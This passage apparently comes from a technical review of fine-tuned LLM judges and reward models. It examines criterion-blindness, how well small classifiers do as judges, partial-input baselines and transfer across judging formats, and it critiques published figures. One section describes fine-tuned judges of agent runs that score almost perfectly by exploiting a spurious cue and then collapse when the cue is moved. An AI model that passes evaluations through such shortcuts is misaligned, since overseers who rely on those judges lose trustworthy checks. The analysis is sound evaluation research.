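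It is much less clear that fine-tuning caused the bias. Zeng and colleagues filtered the adversarial pairs by collecting eight verdicts on each candidate pair, from four ChatGPT-based evaluators that each judged both orders of the answers, and discarding the pair if most of the verdicts were right. The remaining pairs are ones that ChatGPT tended to get wrong, so any judge whose verdicts resemble ChatGPT's should score below 50%. PandaLM was trained on verdicts from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, and it had the lowest score on Neighbor.

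Zeng and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Llama-2-70B-Chat and Falcon-180B-Chat, prompted as evaluators without judge training, also scored below chance on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. The last two are open models several times larger than any of the four judges. Scores below chance on these pairs were therefore normal for language models of the time, with or without judge training, and GPT-4 was one of the few exceptions.

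Zeng and colleagues found the same weakness in two reward models from the AlpacaFarm project. The one trained on labels from language models averaged 31.1% over the four adversarial sets, and the one trained on human labels averaged 38.0%. The four judges averaged 25% to 31% on the same sets.

Huang and colleagues label the GPT-4 column as the November 2023 model, but all five figures are identical to those that Zeng and colleagues had published for the June 2023 model with their simplest prompt, so they were probably copied and mislabeled. The error hardly affects the comparison, but the simplest prompt doesn't show GPT-4 at its best. When Zeng and colleagues added a few rules, such as prioritizing honest execution of the instruction, GPT-4's adversarial average rose from 73.1% to 80.8%. Huang and colleagues did not try such rules on the fine-tuned judges. JudgeLM's standard prompt asks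 it to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and rating level of detail could easily favour the wrong answer in an LLMBar pair.

Singh and colleagues describe newer fine-tuned judges as more robust to common biases than prompted frontier models, so the results for these four judges may not be typical of fine-tuned judges today.

### Factuality, toxicity and safety

In the experiment most directly relevant to criterion-blindness, Huang and colleagues had the judges assess one aspect of an answer, using three public datasets. HaluEval tests whether a judge can spot made-up information in answers to questions, summaries and dialogue. ToxicChat tests whether it can recognise toxic text, and SALAD-Bench tests whether it can pick the safer of two responses.

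For HaluEval and ToxicChat, the judge scored one response at a time, and Huang and colleagues searched for the cut-off score that best separated good responses from bad ones. They ran Auto-J and Prometheus twice, once with the original prompt and once with a prompt adapted to the aspect being judged. If the judges were using the aspect described in the prompt, the adapted prompt should have helped.

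The table gives accuracy, except for ToxicChat, where it gives F1. Auto-J had an accuracy of 87.4% on ToxicChat but an F1 of 52.2, which indicates that most of the texts belong to one class and that Auto-J was poor at finding the others.

| Judge | HaluEval questions | HaluEval summaries | HaluEval dialogue | ToxicChat (F1) | SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J-13B, adapted prompt | 58.3 | 53.1 | 63.1 | 52.2 | 86.9 |
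| Auto-J-13B, original prompt | 59.6 | 53.5 | 64.5 | 51.2 | 71.8 |
| Prometheus-7B, adapted prompt | 47.9 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 58.1 | – |
| Prometheus-7B, original prompt | 48.9 | 46.6 | 53.4 | 61.9 | – |
| JudgeLM-7B | – | – | – | – | 82.5 |
| PandaLM-7B | – | – | – | – | 57.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.5 | 62.6 | 72.1 | 80.8 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4 | 72.5 | 72.0 | 84.5 | 82.8 | 98.8 |

GPT-4 was far ahead on all of these. GPT-3.5 was ahead on most, although Auto-J slightly beat it on HaluEval's questions. Prometheus did no better, or barely better, than guessing on HaluEval, even though it had been trained on 1,000 rubrics.

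On HaluEval and ToxicChat, the adapted prompts made little difference, and in most cases they lowered the score slightly. Huang and colleagues infer that both judges "have lost the general instruction-understanding ability". This inference has three problems.

The change to the prompt was small. For Auto-J on HaluEval, the new prompt asked for a grade "about factuality" and a rating of "the factuality of the response", but was otherwise the same. A judge could miss a cue like that and still be able to follow instructions.

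The criterion may also not have changed which verdict was right. An answer that invents facts is bad under nearly any standard, so a perfect general evaluator would mark it down with either prompt. Like Preference Bench, the test may therefore not require a judge to read the criterion. The study does not report how GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 scored with the original, general prompts, which would have been a useful control. If their scores had also stayed the same, the result would not be evidence about fine-tuning.

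The adapted prompt did seem to matter on SALAD-Bench. Auto-J's accuracy was 71.8% with the original prompt and 86.9% with the adapted one, so the statement that performance stayed roughly the same doesn't hold for that test. Safety is also the aspect where changing the criterion is most likely to change the verdict, since a fluent and complete reply to a dangerous request can be better in general but less safe. The prompt was also adapted more substantially here than for the other tests, because it described what makes a response unsafe.

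The size of that gain is uncertain. F1 rose only from 47.9 to 52.7, and an earlier version of the study reports almost the same F1 for Auto-J on SALAD-Bench but an accuracy of 72.8%, so one of the two accuracies may be an error. (The F1 values look low because Huang and colleagues seem to have averaged over three verdicts, including a tie, which is never correct. Even GPT-4, with 98.8% accuracy, has an F1 of only 65.6.) Whichever accuracy is right, the published figures do not show that Auto-J ignored the criterion.

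### Reasoning and examples in the prompt

General models often do better when the prompt asks them to reason before answering, or when it includes a few solved examples. Huang and colleagues tested whether judges benefit as well. These are the accuracies on PandaLM's test:

| Judge | Normal prompt | Reasoning first | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 68.2 | 68.0 | 41.1 |
| PandaLM-7B | 69.0 | 68.0 | 69.0 |
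| Auto-J-13B | 72.2 | Already in its normal prompt | 68.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4 | 75.8 | 77.1 | 64.9 |

When prompted to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM produced no reasoning and kept printing verdicts in the format they had learned. This is more informative than their scores because it shows directly, without any comparison with GPT-4, that they didn't follow a simple instruction about output format. However, a judge that always prints its verdict first might still be able to apply a new criterion.

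The results with examples support the study's argument less well, because if losing accuracy when given examples were a sign of a task-specific classifier, GPT-4 would be one too. Huang and colleagues say that both techniques improved the proprietary models "by a large margin", but examples lowered GPT-4's accuracy by almost 11 points. Auto-J and PandaLM lost less than that, and only JudgeLM lost more, dropping 27 points. GPT-3.5 gained six points from examples on this test and lost three on JudgeLM's.

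Zeng and colleagues also found that neither technique reliably helps a prompted judge. Adding examples to the prompt made no significant difference to their evaluators. Asking GPT-4 to reason first reduced its average accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial subsets from 80.8% to 76.6%, because the reasoning often biased it further towards the answer that was superficially better.

The published version of the study also trains judges to reason before scoring. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B judge on JudgeLM's data in three ways: without explanations, with the original explanations moved in front of the scores, and with new reasoning from OpenAI's o1-preview. Accuracy on JudgeLM's test was 82.7%, 82.3% and 78.0%, respectively. On SALAD-Bench, a safety test, it was 85.6%, 75.2% and 72.4%. Training on the original explanations therefore barely changed accuracy on JudgeLM's test but lowered it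 by about ten points on SALAD-Bench.

Huang and colleagues take this to mean that even high-quality reasoning does not improve a fine-tuned judge. A narrower reading seems safer, because GPT-4 gave its scores before it wrote the original explanations, and o1-preview wrote its reasoning to fit existing scores. None of this text had helped to produce the scores, so learning to imitate it might not help a judge either. Zhu and colleagues had also tried putting the explanation first, with 3,500 training examples, and agreement with GPT-4 barely changed (75.5% against 75.9%).

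### The missing base models

Huang and colleagues say that after fine-tuning, a judge "has degenerated into a task-specific classifier" and has lost its ability to follow general instructions. Both claims describe a change, but the study doesn't report how the models did before fine-tuning, when Vicuna, LLaMA or Llama-2-chat was prompted to judge on the same tests.

Comparing a fine-tuned judge with GPT-4 doesn't show whether training made the judge degenerate, because that depends on how the base model scored. Suppose the judge gets 82% on an in-domain test and 45% on an out-of-domain test, while GPT-4 gets 84% and 57%. If the base model scored 60% and 45%, training added 22 points in-domain and left the out-of-domain score unchanged. If the base model scored 60% and 55%, training added the same 22 points but lowered the out-of-domain score by 10, and only in this case has the judge degenerated.

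GPT-4 was also much more capable than any of these base models, so some of its lead would have existed regardless of the fine-tuning. The base models' weakness alone can't explain why the lead varied between tests. On JudgeLM's own test, JudgeLM was two points behind GPT-4, but on Auto-J's test it was nearly 12 behind. However, any training that helps more on familiar material will produce that pattern, even if it does no harm elsewhere.

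Some of the base models seem to have had little general ability to lose. Before it was trained as a judge, Vicuna-13B usually failed to print a pair of scores. PandaLM started from LLaMA, a plain text predictor not trained to follow instructions, so it is odd to say that PandaLM lost a general ability to follow them. A loss is more plausible for JudgeLM, whose base model was a working chatbot and might well have explained itself first when asked. Huang and colleagues could have checked this by giving the base model the same prompt, and later studies did add comparisons with the base model.

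Huang and colleagues attribute the narrowing to builders training a judge on a single task with a fixed prompt template. This describes PandaLM well, but it fits Auto-J, which has two formats, and Prometheus, which has 1,000 rubrics, less well. The results partly reflect those differences, since Auto-J coped best with a change of format. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that more training data might ease some of the limitations, though they expect that there will always be new tasks outside its scope. If more data would help, the narrowness they found comes from particular training sets rather than from fine-tuning itself, which is hard to reconcile with their abstract's claim that a fine-tuned judge "inherently operates as a task-specific classifier".

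Their practical advice is more cautious. They tell users to check how much the intended use overlaps with the judge's training, and an earlier version of the study proposed passing the judge's least confident cases to GPT-4. They also had a reason for using the word "classifier" that doesn't depend on GPT-4's lead. A text classifier about a twentieth the size of the 7B Vicuna, trained on the same labels, scored about as well on most of the tests.

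## What follows if a small text classifier scores as well as the judge?

Huang and colleagues used DeBERTaV3-large as their small classifier. It is an encoder, which turns a whole text into a vector but cannot write text. An added layer computes a label or a score from the vector. They trained DeBERTa separately on each of the four judges' training sets, and did the same with both versions of Vicuna-7B, the one that writes its verdict and the one with a classification layer. If the ability to write helped with judging, the version that writes should have scored highest.

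| Model | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test, familiar rubrics | Prometheus's test, new rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, writing its verdict | 82.4 | 72.4 | 47.6 | 0.826 | 0.815 |
| Vicuna-7B, classification layer | 82.2 | 70.9 | 46.8 | 0.846 | 0.831 |
| DeBERTa | 81.3 | 72.3 | 31.7 | 0.835 | 0.813 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 | 0.743 |

It was ahead by at most 1.5 points on the pairwise tests and slightly behind on Prometheus's. DeBERTa scored about as well on every test except Auto-J's, probably because many inputs there are longer than the 512 tokens it could read.

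Accuracy slightly overstates DeBERTa's performance on PandaLM's test. DeBERTa's F1 was 51.8, compared with 60.8 for the Vicuna judge that generated its own verdicts as text. A judge with DeBERTa's accuracy that never predicted a tie would have an F1 of about 51, so DeBERTa had probably learned almost nothing about ties.

A classifier can match the judge's score while being right on different cases. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark in which the judge must find the turn where an AI agent's run went wrong. GPT-4.1, which saw every turn up to the one it was judging, was right on 82 of 163 runs. A word-counting classifier that saw one turn at a time was also right on 82, but both were right on only 36 runs. GPT-4.1 found 54.5% of the errors that agents made unprompted, while the classifier found 20.0%. The classifier made up the difference by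 finding more of the errors that the benchmark's builders had planted.

Huang and colleagues found that their three models mostly gave the same verdicts. On JudgeLM's test, the F1 between any two of them was 83 to 85, compared with 64 to 65 between each of them and GPT-4. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated with one another at 0.95 to 0.98 and with GPT-4's at about 0.63. Huang and colleagues conclude that all three are "inherently classifiers fitting to the same set of supervision".

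### What the agreement shows

Models that fit the same labels well should agree with one another. Labels are noisy, so the best a model can do is predict the average label for a given input, $m(x) = E[y \mid x]$. Two models that come close to $m(x)$ will correlate more strongly with each other than with the labels, because neither can predict the noise. This is true whether $m(x)$ tracks quality or length, so high agreement would be just as likely if all three models had become good evaluators of the kind of answer in the training set.

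The correlations on Prometheus's test do contain a more useful clue. Suppose that two judges correlate with the labels at $r_1$ and $r_2$ and have nothing else in common. Their correlation with each other should then be roughly

$$r_{12} \approx r_1 r_2.$$

For two of the fine-tuned models, this gives about 0.70, far below the observed 0.95 or more, so they share a good deal beyond the labels. For a fine-tuned model and GPT-4, it gives about 0.62, almost exactly the observed figure, so GPT-4 doesn't seem to share what the three fine-tuned models have in common beyond the labels.

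This supports Huang and colleagues' view more strongly than the raw agreement does. GPT-4 wrote each answer in Prometheus's data to deserve a particular score, and some answers must have turned out better or worse than intended. If the fine-tuned models' scores had reflected those differences, GPT-4's scores for the same answers should sometimes have reflected them too. The fine-tuned models seem more likely to have learned how GPT-4 writes when prompted for an answer that deserves a 2. The calculation is rough, though, and these labels are unusually artificial.

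The comparison also doesn't show how the three models perform outside the tasks they were trained on, which determines whether they are task-specific. Huang and colleagues ran only DeBERTa on an outside test, LLMBar. It averaged 40% over the four adversarial sets, against 31% for the published JudgeLM-7B. The researchers suggest that a model trained to write fluent text also comes to prefer fluent text when it judges. The training data could also explain the gap, because they do not report which training set this DeBERTa used or how a Vicuna trained on the same data would have scored.

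The equal scores show that a judge can do well on these tests without being able to write. Model size can still help, since Zhu and colleagues' 33B judge reached about 90% on JudgeLM's test, well above all three models here.

A model with a classification layer is format-bound because its outputs are fixed, but it can still use a rubric included in its input. On rubrics it hadn't seen in training, DeBERTa's scores had a correlation of 0.813 with the labels, compared with 0.745 for the Prometheus model that Kim and colleagues trained without any rubrics. The two models differ in other ways, but DeBERTa probably made some use of the rubric text.

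### A small classifier that works on new material

If being a classifier made a judge narrow, a small encoder should do badly on tasks it wasn't trained on. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a simple kind of judging, deciding whether an answer is correct given a reference answer. The usual method extracts the final answer with a fixed text pattern and compares it with the reference, but this often fails when a model words its answer unexpectedly.

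Their 210-million-parameter encoder takes a question, a candidate answer and a reference answer, and outputs the probability that the candidate is correct. They trained it on about a million examples from seven benchmarks, with answers by 36 models and labels from a larger language model. Eleven human graders agreed with a sample of those labels 97.5% of the time.

They then compared it with other judges on the seven benchmarks and on eight more that it had not trained on. The table shows the judges' average results for each group of benchmarks.

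| Judge | Seven benchmarks in the encoder's training | Eight benchmarks absent from it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 210M | 95.7 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, fine-tuned on the same data | 93.5 | 89.3 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, prompted | 59.6 | 69.7 |
| Qwen-3 14B, prompted | 93.8 | 92.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B, prompted | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| JudgeLM-33B | 53.9 | 63.2 |

The encoder scored slightly higher than two prompted models about 60 times its size on the benchmarks it had trained on. On the other benchmarks, it matched one model and scored slightly below the other. Removing a model family's answers from the training data usually lowered the encoder's accuracy on that family's answers by less than two points.

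The two rows for Qwen-3 0.6B show the same base model before and after fine-tuning, a control that Huang and colleagues' study lacked. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 34 points on familiar benchmarks and about 20 on unfamiliar ones. So training on judgments with one kind of label and a fixed template can improve a judge on tasks it has never seen.

The eight new benchmarks are not very different from the training data, which also consists of multiple-choice questions, questions about a passage, and mathematics. Some also leave little room for a good judge to beat a trivial one. On two sets of competition problems, a judge that called every answer wrong would apparently have been right 80% and 85% of the time, and the encoder scored 90% and 93%.

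JudgeLM did very badly, but the new format and the arbitrary threshold could account for much of the failure. It was built to compare two answers, and here it had to score one, with any score above 5 counted as a verdict of "correct". On a set of school mathematics problems, the 7B version was right 18.9% of the time. BLEURT, an older metric for text similarity, got 18.4%, and the two were within half a point on all five mathematics sets. Both would produce this pattern if they rejected nearly every answer. A different cut-off might have helped JudgeLM a lot, and Huang and colleagues had searched for the best one when they used judges in a similar way.

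Under the definition given earlier, the encoder is still a task-specific classifier. Its input has no place for a criterion, so nobody can ask it which answer is clearer or more polite, and it would fail any criterion reversal. It can handle a broad range of questions and answers but applies one fixed standard, which is also true of small encoders used as safety judges. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues acknowledge this limit and list summarisation, translation and other open-ended tasks as future work.

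### When part of the input is missing

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also trained a version of the encoder without the question in its input. Accuracy fell from 97.7% to 97.3% on multiple choice and from 89.2% to 84.2% on questions about a passage. It stayed at 93.9% on mathematics.

This is a partial-input baseline, a model that tries to predict the label from only some of the input. Niven and Kao's BERT, which picked the right statement without seeing the argument, was another. The method works for any part of a judge's input, including the rubric. Niven and Kao's result revealed a flaw in the data, but this one does not. If the reference answer and the candidate's answer are both 42, a judge hardly needs to see the question.

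If a small classifier scores as well as the judge without seeing part of the input, the test can be passed without that part. Whether that part should have mattered depends on the task. As Xu and Gao point out, the classifier's score doesn't show that a judge with the full input relies on the same cue as the classifier.

A baseline that fails proves even less, because the data may contain a cue that the particular model can't detect. In one set of agent runs that Xu and Gao studied, the faulty step was almost always the last one with written reasoning. A classifier that processed each step separately, using only whether it contained reasoning, found 8.4% of the errors. A rule that compared the steps and picked the last one with reasoning found 99.7%.

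### Reward models and the question

For open-ended answers the question clearly should matter, since a perfect answer to one question is useless for another. Yet the standard way of training reward models gives them surprisingly little reason to read it. If $r(x, y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to question $x$, training on a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$ minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

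where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between the scores into a probability. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, note that each pair of answers usually appears with only one question. A model can therefore widen the gap on every pair by learning which answers look good in general.

They tested this on QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong reward model at the time, using two of the datasets it was trained on. When they replaced each question with others from the same dataset, the gaps between the winning and losing answers' scores stayed centred on their original values. The model still preferred mostly the same answers, even though neither answer in a pair now addressed the question.

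*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. It compared the average score that a reward model gave to the answers to each question with the average human rating. The correlation across questions was between 0.40 and 0.58, depending on the model. Replacing every question with the same generic instruction reduced the correlation to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the scores had depended on the question.

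Both results can be true of the same model. Suppose that

$$r(x, y) = c(x) + s(y),$$

so that the question contributes one amount, $c(x)$, to the score of every answer to it. Changing the question then changes all the scores, but $c(x)$ cancels when one compares two answers to the same question. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski make the point that pairwise training leaves $c(x)$ completely undetermined. A reward model like this would pass a test of whether its scores react to the question and still be unable to tell which of two answers fits the question better.

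Real reward models do somewhat better than that. Each item in the *RMGAP* benchmark (2026) starts with four answers in different styles, and a language model writes a separate prompt to suit each one. For example, a terse definition of armed robbery is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty version with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four answers the same way every time, so it would be right on half the pairs, or on a quarter of the prompts if it had to pick the best of the four. Three reward models from the Skywork series scored between 65% and 70%, so they used the prompt but still made many mistakes on a task that tests little besides matching answers to prompts.

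*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* reports that replacing the question with the wrong one hurt mathematics reward models much more than deleting it. When an 8B reward model picked the best of eight solutions by a small model, the share of correct solutions rose from 24.8% to 35.2%. The share was 32.2% without the question and 24.0% with the wrong question. A worked solution usually repeats the important numbers from the question, which is probably why the reward model could partly do without the question.

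Results from deleting part of the answer are also hard to interpret. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that reward models trained on only the first 40% or 50% of each answer did about as well on a standard benchmark as those trained on whole answers, while those trained on the first 25% or 33% did slightly worse. This could mean that the models score answers by superficial features of the opening, or just that good answers tend to start well.

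Where a reward model does neglect the question, different training can help. Mao and colleagues estimate how much of the score gap between two answers comes from the answers alone, and train first on the pairs where that part is small. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a separate model to reconstruct the question from an answer, and use the reconstruction error as an extra signal. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. They had to turn the signal off for some safety examples, because a refusal can look off-topic even when it is the right answer.

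### Moving a cue instead of deleting it

One can test whether a judge relies on a cue by moving the cue and leaving the right answer where it is. Xu and Gao did this with the 311 agent runs in which the written reasoning stopped at the faulty step. Each run was a 30-step log of an agent playing a text game. The benchmark's builders had created the errors by inserting an instruction into the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. Something about this procedure left the later steps with actions but no written reasoning.

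Xu and Gao fine-tuned two Qwen models on these labels, twice each, and tested the four resulting judges on tasks absent from their training. All four scored between 99.7% and 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. Xu and Gao then left the error unchanged but filled the empty reasoning fields after it with plausible sentences about the task, so that the reasoning continued to the end of the log.

| Judge | Accuracy on original runs | Accuracy with reasoning added after the error |
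|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 58.8 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 57.2 | 48.2 |
| Word classifier, one step at a time | 100 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 99.7–100 | About 1–2 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 99.7–100 | About 64–69 |

The smaller judge failed completely because it had learned where the reasoning stops and very little about errors. Its near-perfect score on the original held-out runs had not revealed this.

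The controls make this result more convincing than most of its kind. The added text lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 4.5 points before fine-tuning, so the text was not especially confusing in itself. Adding a generic sentence to the steps *before* the error, which left the cue in place, did not lower the fine-tuned judges' scores.

Deleting the reasoning would have been a poor substitute for moving the cue. GPT-4.1 barely reacted when the cue moved, but it fell from 58.8% to 15.1% when Xu and Gao removed all the reasoning, because it had needed the information the reasoning contained about the run. The drop alone could easily have suggested that GPT-4.1 had been relying on the cue too.

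Counting only the answers that followed the cue to its new position would also have been a mistake. At most 8.4% of the fine-tuned judges' answers moved to the new last step. The rest of their wrong answers were scattered over the steps after the error, mostly towards the end. A judge that depends on a cue can answer wrongly without it in many ways, and the drop in accuracy reveals that dependence.

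The 8B judge lost about a third of its accuracy on the altered runs but was still more accurate than GPT-4.1 on them. It may have learned to spot some real errors, or it may have picked up a second cue in the wording of the faulty steps. A wording cue is plausible because the word classifier found 91% of the errors without comparing any steps. Rewording the faulty step did not lower the 8B judge's accuracy, but this doesn't rule out a wording cue, because the word classifier still found 273 of 285 reworded errors.

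## Can a judge work in a judging format it was not trained on?

Changing the judging format is a good test of whether a judge depends on the format it was trained on, because the criterion can stay the same. A judge that has learned what makes an answer safe should be able to apply that criterion whether the prompt contains one answer or two. The correct verdicts should also be consistent across formats. If one answer deserves a 4 and another a 2, the first should win when a judge compares them.

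Capable prompted judges come close to this ideal. *JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the separate scores, pairwise choices and rankings given by models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the scores were converted into pairwise choices or rankings, they matched the ones the models gave directly about 89% of the time. The direct choices matched the direct rankings 95% of the time. Weaker judges were less consistent. Since even capable judges are not perfectly consistent across formats, a fine-tuned judge doesn't need to be either to count as general.

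One format may also be harder than another. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like answers sound in 47 languages, found that models with no judge training graded answers better when they saw two side by side, by up to 12.4 points of macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the possible verdicts). Counting ties as errors can make the difference look larger. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 picked the answer humans preferred in 83.1% of Auto-J's test pairs when it saw both answers, but in only 54.3% when it scored them separately and a tie counted as an error. By that measure alone, GPT-4 would seem to depend on seeing answers in pairs. The same-base control helps here too, because the untrained model faces the same difficulties.

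### A judge trained on single images

The clearest experiment of this kind is the image-judging study mentioned earlier, *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. Researchers at Meta trained Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model that reads images and text, on about 33,500 labelled examples from six datasets. Each example asked a yes-or-no question about one image, such as whether it was safe, matched a description or looked natural. They trained one judge on all six datasets by SFT and another by RL.

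They then tested both judges on MJ-Bench, a benchmark absent from the training data. In one part, the judge picks the safer of two images, and in the other, it picks the image that better matches a text. Both judges had been trained on these criteria, but not to compare images. The table gives macro-F1.

| Judge | Safety, one image | Safety, two images | Text match, one image (SeeTRUE) | Text match, one image (ImageReward) | Text match, two images |
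|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base | 72.8 | 73.1 | 80.0 | 55.1 | 59.4 |
| SFT | 89.5 | 49.4 | 82.3 | 63.3 | 55.8 |
| RL | 85.2 | 82.2 | 83.7 | 65.0 | 60.6 |

On safety, the SFT judge scored the highest of the three on single images, the format it was trained on, and by far the lowest on pairs, which were new to it. Training had raised its score by 17 points on single images and lowered it by 24 on pairs. The two trained judges scored within two points of each other on the other five single-image tests, so those tests did not reveal the difference.

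This is much better evidence that training did harm than Huang and colleagues had, because it includes the base model. The base model did about equally well on safety in both formats, so the pairs were probably not much harder in themselves.

The effects were smaller for matching images to text. On image pairs, the SFT judge scored 3.6 points below the base model and the RL judge only 1.2 points above it, although RL had added 3.7 and 9.9 points on the two single-image tests. RL preserved the base model's ability to compare how well images match a text, but there is little sign that RL improved that ability.

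MJ-Bench is the only held-out benchmark in the study, and its two parts differ considerably in how much SFT hurts performance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the SFT prompts required a one-word answer with no explanation, while the RL prompts required written reasoning before the verdict. A judge that can describe both images before choosing might handle a new format better however it was trained. Separating the two effects would require an SFT judge that also learned to reason first.

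### No verdict, or the wrong verdict

The SFT judge's score of 49.4 could mean that it chose between the images more or less at random, or that it often printed "Safe" or "Unsafe", as it had learned to do, when asked which image was safer. Scoring scripts usually count such output as an error.

A simple calculation shows that the score can't distinguish these cases. Suppose that each image position is correct equally often, that the judge gives a usable verdict on a share $u$ of the pairs, and that a share $p$ of those verdicts is right, with errors spread evenly. Then

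$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{2pu}{1+u}.$$

A judge that guesses on every pair ($u = 1$, $p = 0.5$) scores 50. A judge that gives a usable verdict on only 51% of pairs, but is as accurate on those as the base model ($p = 0.731$), scores 49.4. The study doesn't report how many outputs were unusable, so either explanation is possible.

Unusable output is easier to detect and fix than a wrong verdict in a valid format, which a script can't tell from a correct one. When the output is unusable, a script can flag it, query the model again, or restrict the model to the permitted verdicts. When Kim and colleagues tested models without judge training, they kept resampling until they could extract a verdict. They call this impractical for regular use, but it makes the comparison a fairer test of judgment.

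RL and written reasoning don't guarantee usable output either. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested judges on pairs of answers to reasoning problems and reported systematic output format problems in two RL-trained 7B judges, JudgeLRM and RM-R1. These judges averaged 25.7% and 21.8% consistent accuracy, compared with 35.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7B model not trained as a judge. The paper did not report this problem for the 14B version of RM-R1, which reached 46.1%. These were pairwise judges doing pairwise tasks, so a judge can fail in this way even when the judging format hasn't changed.

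Small drops after a change of prompt are also hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues wrote a new prompt for the CompassJudger family of judges that left out an instruction to solve the problem before judging. On one benchmark, the new prompt raised the 7B judge's accuracy by about three points but lowered the 14B and 32B judges' accuracy by four to five. Changing the scoring code had a larger effect. For the 7B judge with its original prompt, the benchmark's own scripts gave 34.4% and the researchers' implementation gave 45.7%.

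### Training on both formats

The obvious remedy is to train a judge on every format it will need. To train the successor to Prometheus on pairwise comparison, Kim and colleagues paired up the five scored answers to each question in the original training set. This gave ten pairs per question, with the higher-scored answer as the winner. GPT-4 wrote new feedback comparing the answers in each pair.

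They then trained two base models, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B, in several ways. The table shows the average correlation with GPT-4's scores on three pointwise benchmarks and average agreement with humans on three pairwise benchmarks.

| Training | Mistral, scores | Mistral, pairs | Mixtral, scores | Mixtral, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Single answers only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
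| Pairs only | – | 72.6% | – | 75.4% |
| Both formats together | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Two judges, merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Training only on single answers improved Mixtral's scoring but lowered its performance on pairwise comparisons by ten points. The same training did not lower Mistral's pairwise performance. Tied scores may explain part of Mixtral's drop if the judge scored the two answers separately, as the first Prometheus did on pairwise tests.

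Training on both formats together produced judges that could handle both, but they scored single answers less well than judges trained only on that task. Merging avoided this cost. Kim and colleagues trained one judge on single answers and another on pairs, starting from the same base model, and then combined their weights. In the simplest version, each weight of the final judge is an average,

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{single}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pair}},$$

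where $\alpha$ sets the influence of the single-answer judge. The released judges use a variant called DARE, which first drops a random part of the changes made by training and scales up the rest.

The merged judges had the best averages in both formats. Compared with the untrained base, merging raised Mistral's correlation by 0.21 and its pairwise accuracy by 9.4 points. For Mixtral, the gains were 0.13 and 4.6 points. (The paper gives two different figures for the merged Mistral judge on one of the pointwise benchmarks. With the lower one its average would be 0.61, which is still the highest.)

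Averaging two models can help simply by cancelling some of their errors, so Kim and colleagues also merged judges trained on the same format with different random seeds. These merges brought no gain. Two Mistral judges trained on pairwise comparisons scored 72.2% after merging, against 72.6% for one alone. The benefit therefore seems to come from combining the formats.

Merging can also cause invalid output. With one alternative method of combining the weights, the merged judge often gave a whole number instead of choosing between two answers.

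None of this shows that the merged judge can work in a format that neither of the models merged into it was trained on. Kim and colleagues say that Prometheus 2 can only score from 1 to 5 or choose between A and B, and that users may also want a 1-to-10 scale, a ranking of five answers or a checklist. They suggest that training and merging a judge for each added format might work, but they didn't test this.

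### Building pairs out of single answers

Training on pairs of answers can also help a judge that will only see single answers. Single-answer training data contain answers to different questions, which differ in many ways at once, so it may be unclear which difference determined the label. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) try to isolate that difference in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*.

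For each labelled answer, one language model writes a new answer to the same question that should get the opposite label. For example, if the original answer gives advice on picking pockets, the new one refuses. A second model compares the two answers in both orders, and the pair enters the training set only if both verdicts agree with the original label. The judge trains on both the single answers and the pairs.

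Zangooei and colleagues trained a separate version of Qwen3-8B for each of six yes-or-no criteria, including correctness and safety, and tested it on single answers. These are the average macro-F1 scores:

| Training | Macro-F1 on single answers |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Two judges, merged | 86.6 |
| Single answers only | 87.9 |
| Single answers and pairs together | 90.4 |

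Training on pairs alone barely improved the judge's grading of single answers, even though the pairs used the same questions and criteria. Pairwise labels don't indicate where the pass mark is, so a judge can rank every pair correctly and still pass or fail single answers wrongly. The result therefore need not mean that the judge was tied to its training format. A failure to transfer from pairs to single answers is weaker evidence of narrowness than a failure in the other direction.

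Adding the pairs to the single answers raised the average by 2.5 points, but the pairwise format may not explain the whole gain. The pairs also introduced newly written answers and nearly doubled the number of training examples. Adding the new answers as single examples with their own labels would have been a useful control. Zangooei and colleagues also didn't test the final judge on pairs, so the result shows that it improved at judging single answers, but not whether it can work in both formats.

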